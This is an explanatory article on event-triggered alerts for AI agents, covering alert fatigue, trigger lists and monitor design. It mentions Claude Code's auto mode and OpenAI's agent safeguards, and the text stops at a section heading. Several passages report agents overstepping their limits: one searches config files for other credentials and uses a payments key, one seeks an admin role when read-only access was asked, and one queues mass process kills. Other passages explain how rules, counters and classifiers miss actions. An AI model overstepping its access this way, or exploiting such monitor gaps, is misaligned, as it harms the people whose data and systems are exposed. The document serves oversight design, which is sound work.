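# Event-triggered alerts for overseeing AI agents: choosing what to flag and avoiding alert fatigue

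## What is an event-triggered alert, and what is alert fatigue?

An event-triggered alert is a notice that a computer system sends to a person when an event meets a preset condition. Hospital monitors send one when a patient's heart rate goes outside set limits, and chemical plant control rooms use them too, though hospitals and plants usually call them "alarms". Companies now use such alerts to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through software tools, not only by answering in text. Alert fatigue is a decline in a person's attention or response to alerts after they have received many, most of them unimportant.

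Alerts are one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. In that framework, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly distinguishes oversight that has a tangible effect on outcomes from a symbolic gesture. By that standard, an alert fails if it changes nothing, even if it arrives on time.

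### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to fix a sales report that fails every night. The agent works through tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, sending a message or changing a file. The whole sequence of steps is called its trajectory. On the fourteenth call, the database rejects the agent's password. The agent searches the company's configuration files, finds the payments team's key, and issues a command to log in with it.

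The case is invented, but it reflects real behaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent that met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking anyone.

At the retailer, a monitor checks every tool call. The monitor may consist of fixed rules, a second AI model, or both. It compares the login with the company's trigger list, which is the agreed list of events that should reach a person and how urgent each one is. A trigger is a condition that causes an alert when an event meets it. One trigger on the list is the use of a password or key that nobody gave the agent for this task. Some keys are there for everyone to use, so a login can match this trigger more or less closely. The monitor therefore gives the login a suspicion score, say 78 out of 100. The company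 has set its threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert, at 60.

The alert goes to the overseer, the person who can stop, correct or permit the agent. In this example, that is the engineer on duty. She opens the trajectory, sees that the original request concerned only a report, confirms with the payments team that nobody lent out the key, and stops the agent. This takes eleven minutes. An alert by itself does not pause the agent, so the agent had time to log in and read two tables of customer data.

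Even this required several things to go right. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. For intervention, they add that the overseer must be able to act and that a workable action must exist. The alert could have left out where the key came from or appeared in a channel with two hundred others, or the engineer could have lacked permission to stop another team's agent.

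### Alerts, approval prompts, blocks, audits and logs

An approval prompt, which holds an action until a person allows or refuses it, would have caught the login earlier. The agent would have waited those eleven minutes without reading anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several large agent platforms work this way. The agent pauses before a consequential action, a person receives structured information, and work resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Every action that meets the rule is delayed and needs a decision, even if it is harmless. Users can reduce these interruptions with an allow-rule, a standing permission that lets a kind of action run without a prompt.

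An automatic block stops the action almost instantly and without human attention, but a mistaken block disrupts the agent's work. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a blocked agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path. The software brings in the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Blocks and alerts can also be used together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, the company built a classifier (a model that sorts events into categories) for its test environments. When the classifier flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

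In a random audit, somebody reads a sample of finished trajectories, whether or not a monitor found anything in them. The audit doesn't delay the agent, and the sample size determines how much people have to read. But an audit happens too late to stop what it finds, and an audit of one trajectory in a hundred would have had a one-in-a-hundred chance of including the payments login. Random audits are particularly useful for finding dangers that no trigger covers, which gives some idea of how much the monitor misses.

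The log is the record of what the agent did. Nobody needs to read it until they have a reason to, but keeping it costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much to be practical, and that the data is held by several firms that do not share it. The other methods still depend on the log. The engineer in the example could judge the alert only because she had a trajectory to open.

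Much of the evidence about people who oversee agents concerns approval prompts, and it applies only partly to alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a planted dangerous command, is stronger evidence. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so their scrutiny depends heavily on what they are reviewing.

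Alerts and prompts both require people to repeatedly judge events that mostly turn out to be harmless. A prompt interrupts the user's own work, and approving it gets the work moving again, while an overseer who dismisses an alert gains only a little quiet. An alert should also be more worth reading, because a monitor has already picked out the event as suspicious, whereas Claude Code's standard prompts cover commands and file changes in general. However, the person answering a prompt set the task and knows what they wanted, while an overseer may never have seen the task before. The agent also carries on if nobody answers an alert, whereas an action that needs approval does not happen until someone answers the prompt.

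*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) goes further and argues that a person who must approve every output is a gate in the process, and that routine approval is not oversight. This is a claim about what should count as oversight, and a careful person at an approval prompt can still stop a dangerous command. But the claim fits alerts, which are meant to let someone supervise a running system without holding it up.

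### The four outcomes

Every event a monitor inspects has one of four outcomes. Suppose the retailer's agents make 10,000 tool calls in a day, and 20 of them are dangerous.

| | Dangerous events | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alert | 16 true alerts | 499 false alarms | 515 |
| Monitor stays silent | 4 misses | 9,481 correct silences | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

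Four measures follow from these invented counts:

- The base rate is the share of all events that are dangerous: 20 / 10,000 = 0.2%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the monitor flags: 499 / 9,980 = 5%.
- The miss rate is the share of dangerous events that it does not flag: 4 / 20 = 20%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real danger: 16 / 515, or about 3%.

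The first three figures look respectable for a monitor and the fourth looks very poor, although all four describe the same day. They differ because the false alarm rate is a share of the thousands of harmless events, while precision is a share of the alerts. A developer testing the monitor sees the 5% false alarm rate, but the overseer sees the 3% precision, since she opens about 31 false alarms for each true alert, mostly because dangerous events are rare. Software developers usually call the false alarm rate the "false positive rate" and the miss rate the "false negative rate", as Anthropic does for auto mode.

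The table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness, and Gaube and colleagues build it into their framework. On their account an overseer looks for cues, and evidence accumulates until there is enough to justify stepping in. The theory separates two things that a bare count of errors runs together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a detector tells danger from harmlessness. The criterion, c, is how much evidence it needs before it flags anything. With H for the hit rate (1 minus the miss rate) and F for the false alarm rate, the standard formulas are:

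d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The retailer's monitor, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. The positive c means that it is biased towards not flagging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses the same measures for language models as overseers, gives the example of a 99% hit rate with a 58% false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.3. An overseer with those figures misses almost nothing because it flags far more readily, but it is slightly worse than the retailer's monitor at telling good from bad. Moving a threshold changes c, but raising d′ requires better information or a better detector.

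The system catches a dangerous event only if the monitor flags it and a person then recognises the alert as real. If the engineer recognises three-quarters of the 16 true alerts, she catches 12 of the 20 dangerous events. The combined miss rate is then 40%, twice the monitor's own 20%.

All this assumes that each event is either dangerous or harmless. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, objected that in many real settings what counts as a signal varies with context and over time, and they reworked the formulas so that an event can be a signal to some degree. Many agent actions are hard to classify for this reason. For example, sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers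 with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement; the pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan chose mostly hard cases, and the reviewers were not people, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, a different labeller would probably count some of the 499 false alarms in the table as true alerts.

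### What alert fatigue is, and what it is not

The term is best known from medicine. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, describes busy workers who become desensitised to safety alerts and then ignore them or fail to respond properly. It attributes this to the number of alerts, made worse by the fact that the vast majority have no clinical consequence. AHRQ PSNet points out that clinicians are therefore right to ignore most alerts, but the habit extends to the few that warn of serious harm. In signal detection terms, an overseer with alert fatigue may read less closely, which lowers her sensitivity, or she may want more evidence before she believes an alert, which raises her criterion. Either way, the share of true alerts she recognises drops below three-quarters.

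Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, can lead to the same missed danger as alert fatigue but comes from nearly the opposite attitude. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who over-trust automated outputs and stop keeping up their own understanding of the task, and treats this separately from the fatigue that repeated approval requests produce. An overseer with automation bias accepts the agent's explanation that the payments key was fine to use, or assumes that all is well because the monitor has raised no alerts, while one with alert fatigue has stopped taking the monitor seriously. Fewer and better alerts should help with fatigue, but they might well deepen the trust of someone who already relies on the monitor too much.

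Alerts can also go unread without any decline in attention, because the alert load (the number of alerts one person receives in a given time) is too high for the time available. If each of the day's 515 alerts takes two minutes, reading them all takes about 17 hours. There is some evidence that alert fatigue and lack of time are separate problems in practice. In a study of primary care clinicians that AHRQ PSNet summarises, clinicians overrode alerts more often when there were several for one patient, but override rates were not associated with overall workload.

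Even an attentive overseer with time to spare may not know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI coding agents. They ran tests and reviewed the results, but none of those checks produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. Reducing the number of alerts would do little to help overseers who don't know what to look for.

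These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic says that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed, as false positives, training environments that its automated monitors had flagged, and that flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At the time, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Fatigue, haste, or a failure to see the flaw would each explain the dismissals, and Anthropic does not say which it was.

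### Why volume makes this pressing for agents

An overseer's capacity stays roughly fixed as the number of agents grows. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls human attention the scarce resource in oversight because one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds. If the retailer runs ten times as many agents and its monitor's false alarm rate stays at 5%, the engineer on duty will receive about 5,000 false alarms a day. To keep her load the same, the company must either cut that rate to 0.5% or add nine more engineers.

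The events are also becoming more consequential. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or carrying out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic says that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, and that by April 2026 its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional approaches to access and monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that this can persist unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

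More alerts therefore don't guarantee more safety. Turan argues that a system that refers five hundred actions a day to a reviewer can be more dangerous than one that refers five, because the reviewer has got used to clicking "approve" by the time a harmful action appears. He supports this with a simulation that assumes reviewers tire as requests pile up, so it shows only what follows if they do. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones, and the Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out.

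## Which agent actions should always reach a person?

If an overseer can read only a few dozen alerts a day, someone has to decide which events should trigger one. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft told US standards officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. A monitor could find those actions by flagging whatever looks unusual, or it could flag every action on a trigger list set in advance, however normal the action looks.

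### Why fix a list in advance?

Unusual actions, such as finding a new way to sort a spreadsheet, are often harmless. Dangerous actions can also be routine, as when an agent has copied customer records to an outside server every night for more than a month.

Some events also deserve attention even when they are very unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose checking an alert costs the retailer $3 of an engineer's time, and losing its customer database would cost $3 million. If the check would prevent the loss, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a wrongful deletion is above one in a million. A monitor is unlikely to distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so the retailer is better off flagging every deletion than estimating the risk of each. This works only while such events are rare. If agents delete test databases five hundred times a day, the retailer has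 to flag only deletions of live databases, or the engineer will stop reading the alerts.

Other people can also check a written list. Anthropic's auto mode has a second model review Claude Code's actions in place of the user. On the day of its release, the software developer Willison (2026) printed the default rules with a single command and published some of them, with his objections, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The rules allowed the agent to install any package that a project already declares. That would not stop an attacker who slips malicious code into such a package, as had happened to LiteLLM that same morning. A suspicion score would be hard to criticize so specifically. An auditor can likewise search the logs for events that match the list and check whether each one produced an alert.

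### The objection that every list is incomplete

Anthropic acknowledges in its engineering post on auto mode that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". It is referring to the overly broad permissions that auto mode suspends, but the point applies equally to dangerous actions. The post mentions more than twenty default block rules, while Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists more than forty kinds of blocked action, though the two counts may not use the same unit. Few people would have thought of some of the newer entries in advance, such as posting a link to a public diagram service when the link itself contains the data, or an agent sending keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate its own controls.

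Harm is harder to catch when it results from a series of steps that are each permitted. For example, a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per order can spend $50,000 across ten orders without breaking that limit.

A list can partly address this by including combinations of actions. The retailer could add an entry for the running total with each supplier. Similarly, one of the default rules that Willison reproduced allows read-only operations unless the record clearly shows that the agent is using them to scout for a blocked action. Bengio and colleagues cite advice from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, to check for failures across sequences of steps as well as before and during single actions.

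But somebody has to think of a combination before adding it, so adding combinations only partly answers the objection. The list is also only a minimum. A monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour in general can raise other alerts, random audits can find what both have missed, and people can add those findings to the list. The objection therefore counts against using a list alone, and against companies that treat a lack of alerts from the list as proof that nothing went wrong.

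### What earns an event a place on the list

The most obvious criterion is severity, or how much harm the action could do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company sorted tasks and actions when it wrote its rules for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI considered how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Its example of a severe mistake was sending a large sum to the wrong person. Buying the wrong shoes would only annoy the user, but OpenAI still wanted a safeguard before the agent completed a purchase.

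Irreversibility should be judged separately from severity, as an OpenAI test shows. The company ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical prompts and found 13 harmful errors, 8 of which a user could undo within minutes. OpenAI classed the other 5 as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. They included a wrong item in a food delivery and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The delivery error can't be undone once the food is eaten but does little harm, while the reminder takes seconds to correct but could hurt someone who doesn't notice the mistake.

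Whether an action is reversible also depends on where it happens. Auto mode lets Claude edit most files in the project folder without a check, partly because people can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which would bundle an agent's actions so that people could reverse them together. If that worked reliably, a company could take some actions off its list.

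An action's reach matters because people outside the user's workspace haven't agreed to the risk and may not know that an agent is running. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. In another incident Anthropic reports, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's analysis of past sessions combines severity, reversibility and reach in a single scale from 0, a reversible change to a local file, to 10, irreversible harm to the whole company. A single score makes sessions easy to compare, but a trigger list should treat the three factors separately, because irreversibility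 affects how soon the alert must arrive and reach affects who should receive it.

Anthropic uses a separate scale for authorisation, meaning how explicitly the user asked for the action. The same command can be fine or alarming depending on the request. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A request can also authorise only part of what the agent tries to do. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude sought a role with full administrative control of the account.

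An action that weakens oversight should always reach a person, even if it does no direct damage. Switching off a log makes everything the agent does afterwards harder to check, yet it would score close to zero on a scale of harm because it harms nobody at the time and takes seconds to reverse. Auto mode's default rules block Claude from disabling automated checks on code, approving its own changes, writing to the transcripts of its sessions, and launching another agent that runs without approval or isolation. Bengio and colleagues report a related recommendation in Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent: kill switches should run on a separate layer that the agent cannot alter.

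The remaining criterion, whether a person can still act in time, usually decides what kind of response an event needs. The engineer in the earlier example took eleven minutes to stop an agent, so an alert about a bank transfer that clears in ten seconds would reach her too late. The company has to block the transfer or hold it for approval. An alert works well for an order the supplier will ship tomorrow. If the damage is complete and nobody can repair it, an immediate alert helps only if the agent might do the same thing again.

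### Claude Code's default rules

Anthropic sorts the default block rules of auto mode into four groups:

- "Destroy or exfiltrate" covers irreversible loss and leaks, such as force pushes, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data outside the company.
- "Degrade security posture" covers actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, such as disabling logs, installing keys that give lasting access, or changing the agent's own permissions.
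- "Cross trust boundaries" covers acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as running code from outside sources. It also covers searching stores of passwords and keys for ones that work.
- "Bypass review or affect others" covers skipping safeguards on shared systems, for example by releasing software to customers or altering jobs that the agent did not create.

Most of these are soft rules, which a user can override by specifically describing the action the agent is about to take. Users can't override a hard deny this way. The only built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies. A hard deny on exfiltration makes sense because nobody can recall leaked data. But some deletions are just as permanent, so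 it is less clear why a user who names the exact resource can generally authorise Claude to destroy it.

When one of these rules blocks an action, the work continues without waiting for a person to decide, so the rules are not quite a trigger list. The user gets a notification and can approve the action afterwards from a list of recent blocks. A company that wants a person to decide beforehand can add a rule that forces an approval prompt, for instance before every code push.

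The rules also use terms that each company has to define. Until a company names its sensitive servers, auto mode relies on broad guesses, such as treating any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive, which might miss a live payments server called "atlas". There is also no settled answer to which actions are dangerous. In March 2026 the defaults blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, but they now allow it.

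### OpenAI's three tiers

Bengio and colleagues describe three tiers of safeguards in Operator. In the confirmation tier, the agent asks the user before taking an action with real-world consequences, such as buying something or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, watch mode pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. In the strictest tier, the agent refuses the task, as it does with bank transactions and stock trades.

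In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 tasks. On a set of artificial examples, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse. A rule that certain actions must always reach a person will therefore occasionally fail. One weakness of the confirmation tier is that the agent itself has to ask. If it doesn't recognise that a button will send a message, it may press it without asking. Watch mode depends less on the agent's understanding because it applies to a whole site, but the user has to sit and watch, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

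OpenAI kept all three tiers when it moved Operator to its o3 model. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a successor whose safeguards build on Operator's, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, still lists confirmations for "high-impact actions", refusals, and watch mode on "certain sites". OpenAI decides which actions and sites these phrases cover.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a restricted environment and must request approval to cross its boundary. A feature called Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of the company's own traffic. A person therefore sees very few of them, although requests to operate desktop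 applications still go to the user.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists four kinds of action that the feature is meant to block: sending private data or secrets to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. Anthropic's rules include close counterparts to all four, as well as a group for bypassing review and affecting other people, which has no separate heading in OpenAI's summary. Purchases and personal messages are central to OpenAI's list for consumers but hardly appear in either company's list for programmers. A company that copies another's list may therefore get one suited to a different kind of work.

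### What governments require

Official documents are mostly less specific than the companies' lists. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is guidance, and the Chinese text is a set of commitments by an industry alliance. Bengio and colleagues summarise both, along with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Articles 26 and 73 of the Act add duties for deployers, who use an AI system, and providers, who develop it or put it on the market.

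| Document | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Human approval at significant checkpoints, with four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries that users define | What counts as high stakes, and how far behaviour must depart from normal |
| Chinese industry commitments | Developers show users the full chain of steps and actively flag critical operations | Which operations are critical |
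| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems must let people oversee them, override their outputs and stop them | Which events should prompt a person to step in |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and report serious incidents | How many alerts or systems one person can handle |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths and some other cases | What should have reached a person before the incident |

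Singapore's four triggers are the closest to a trigger list in the sense used here. Two match the criteria of severity and irreversibility. Another, "outlier behaviour", covers anything that looks unusual. None of the four specifically covers tampering with oversight, so an organisation that follows the framework should add that trigger itself.

Article 73 is the closest the EU Act comes to a list of events. It covers serious incidents such as deaths, grave harm to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but these are reported to a regulator after the harm has happened. Article 14 requires something like a stop button but doesn't specify when to use it. A provider could meet that wording with a good stop button even if its alerts were poor, although the article also calls for overseers to be able to detect anomalies.

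The EU duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that buys stock for a shop would probably not count as high-risk. The duties also have not taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved their start to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

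### A worked example: the purchasing agent

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example gives an agent the job of buying stock. The agent compares quotes, emails suppliers and places orders of up to $5,000 each. Suppliers accept cancellations until the next morning, and the bank sends all of the day's payments at 6 p.m. The retailer could sort eight events like this:

| Event | Response | Reason |
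|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to email the customer list to a supplier | Block | Nobody can recall the data, and no purchase requires it |
| The agent tries to raise its own $5,000 limit | Block | A higher limit would weaken the control on every later order |
| The agent changes a supplier's bank details because an email asked it to | Notify now | The email may be a fraud, but no money moves until 6 p.m. |
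| The agent places six orders of $4,500 with one supplier in an afternoon | Notify now | Each order is within the limit, but the total is $27,000 and the retailer can still cancel |
| The agent places a first order, for $400, with a new supplier | Review within a day | The possible loss is small, but a bad supplier could become a regular one |
| The agent accepts a substitute product that costs 12% more than the quote | Review within a day | The retailer can return the goods, and one such purchase does little harm |
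| The agent repeats last month's order at the usual price | Log only | The order is authorised, modest and easy to cancel |
| The agent reads 300 supplier web pages in an hour instead of the usual 40 | Log only | Reading the pages changes nothing |

The attempt to raise the limit should also produce an alert, even though the block prevented the immediate harm. An agent that tried to loosen its own controls may try another way, and someone should find out why it made the first attempt.

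Timing matters most for the change of bank details. If the bank paid instantly, the alert would arrive after the money had gone, so the retailer would have to hold the change until somebody had phoned the supplier. The evening payment run usually leaves time to act on an alert, but not if the email arrives at 5:50, so the retailer also needs a rule that holds payments to any new account until somebody has checked it.

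Authorisation would change only some of these responses. If a buyer had asked for exactly those six orders to prepare for a holiday sale, she would learn nothing new from an alert, and a log entry would be enough. Her approval of the new bank details should count for less, because the email that misled the agent could mislead her too.

Reading 300 pages is the most unusual event in the table, and a monitor that looked only for anomalies might well rank it first. One of the pages could contain instructions an attacker planted for the agent. But those instructions can do harm only through what the agent does next, such as emailing the customer list or changing an account number, and the retailer already has entries for both.

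## How does software recognise those actions?

People write trigger lists in ordinary language, but a monitor has to match each entry against thousands of tool calls. Some are easy to match. If the retailer's purchasing software has a function for editing bank details, one rule can catch every use of it. It is harder to notice that an email contains the customer list, and harder still to tell whether six large orders are what the buyer asked for. Companies therefore tend to combine several kinds of monitor and run the cheapest first.

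### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks a tool's name and input text, such as a command, file path or email address. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same input, but it makes errors because it matches words without interpreting their meaning.

Small differences in wording can make a rule miss an action. Anthropic describes a rule that makes Claude Code ask for approval before any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. Programmers can also write the command with an option between those two words, and the rule doesn't match that version.

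Rules also produce false alarms when they match a word without checking what the agent is doing with it. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) tested rules for an assistant that works in Google's office software. The rules flagged 7 of 205 harmless cases (3.4%). One set of rules matched the word "drafts" and flagged requests to discard drafts, even though deleting a draft makes a leak less likely. A second check of the verb removed many of these errors.

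Rules of this kind can't cover some entries at all. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in permission rules. Those rules can't enforce "never commit secrets", for example, which means never saving passwords or keys into a project's code. A rule can block a file based on its location, but a password can turn up in any file.

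A rule about tools also depends on knowing what each tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of labelling 120 tools by their consequences. Matching keywords in a tool's name and description identified the main action for 78.3% of the tools, while a language model identified it for 90.0%. Keyword matching identified the complete set of consequences for 43.3% of the tools, and the model did so for 72.5%. The model also gave inconsistent answers when it labelled the same ambiguous tools several times. A company with a few dozen tools would do better to have a person label them once.

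### Counters and anomaly scores

A counter keeps a running total and raises an alert when the total passes a limit, so it can catch harm that builds up from permitted steps, such as the purchasing agent's six orders of $4,500. It needs little more than a stored number for each agent or supplier, but it can't show why the number is high. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a monitor that flags anyone who makes 60 or more requests a minute. In a test that sent about 250 samples a second, the monitor flagged the test traffic, and false alarms rose sharply. A counter also misses anything that stays under its limit, such as one large order a day for a month.

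An anomaly score replaces the fixed limit with a comparison to past behaviour. A simple version is:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the current count, m is the usual average and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies. Suppose the purchasing agent reads an average of 40 web pages an hour, with a standard deviation of 20. An hour in which it reads 300 pages has a score of 13, and a company might flag anything above 3. The company doesn't have to choose a separate limit for every tool and supplier, but the monitor needs a history to compare against. A new agent has no history, and a holiday sale can make a lot of ordinary work look unusual. The monitor can also miss steady harm, because a month of nightly data leaks becomes part of the average.

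### A language model that judges one action

A language model can read the user's request alongside the action and judge whether the request covers it. It can also recognise a list of customers whatever the file is called. Each check requires an extra model call, usually while the agent waits. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, timed a model that approved or blocked shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The model took a median of 3.3 seconds per decision and cost $0.017 per task.

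A model that detects harmful content well may still judge permission badly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence that somebody had authorised it. For example, a refund is allowed until a manager withdraws the employee's authority to issue it. Qwen3Guard, a model that detects unsafe content, allowed all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two other models judged all 160 correctly, but one of them wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests in a second test, which used examples from real access-control software.

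*Parallax* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in its own system. A small classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text wrongly blocked 14 of 50 harmless actions when the system applied it to every type of action. The system's fixed rules blocked none of them, although a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of several per cent.

Counting blocked actions can also make a broken monitor look strict. When Jing and colleagues asked a small monitor model to set out its findings and evidence in a structured report, it returned no usable decision for at least 117 of 160 requests, and the system blocked all of those. Forcing the model's output into a fixed format made its decisions usable, though some were still wrong.

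Software that is good at judging whether an action is permitted may still fail to predict what a command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", which normally deletes temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their examples it removes the source code as well. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which a script or program hid the harm, and paired each with a safe version that used the same request and command. With no approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode, running on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own.

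Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It gives a model a short report of what changed, then keeps or undoes the result. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%. Making the monitor stricter did not make up for lacking this information. Without the report, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% with it. But the researchers designed both the system and the test, which included no attacker who adapts to Caper. The method also works only for effects that the computer can undo. The retailer couldn't test an email to a supplier this way, because a sent email can't be taken back.

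### Claude Code's auto mode, step by step

Auto mode combines fixed rules, a language model and a counter. Anthropic describes how the version released in March 2026 handled each action:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. They also allow whatever the user's own allow-rules cover, except rules broad enough to let any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review.
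3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. Its first stage gives a one-word answer without any reasoning, and its instructions are to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reads the same material and reasons through the decision. The action goes ahead if this stage approves it.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent gets the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the agent stops and the decision goes to a person.

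The exception in the first step matters because many users have very broad allow-rules. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules with much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python code.

Splitting the classifier into two stages saves money because only actions flagged by the first stage need the second stage's slower reasoning. Both stages receive the same input except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the processing from the first.

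The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It excludes the agent's own messages because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by including a claim that the user had already agreed. It also excludes tool outputs, since a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

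The classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. It had the fewest misses when it was given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Without the tool results, the classifier often can't determine where something came from. If the agent repairing the retailer's sales report found the payments key with the built-in file reader, the fixed rules would allow that step. The classifier would then receive a request to fix a report and a command to log in to the payments system. It might well block the login on that basis, but it wouldn't receive the file that held the key, or any note in the file explaining who was allowed to use the key.

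Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called subagents. To a subagent, the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so anything in it can seem authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts and reviews its actions when it finishes.

The limits on refusals are meant to catch an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. They also mean that a single mistaken block usually just makes the agent retry, without interrupting anyone. But the counter tracks only refusals, so if the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action, nobody is alerted.

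### How often auto mode is wrong

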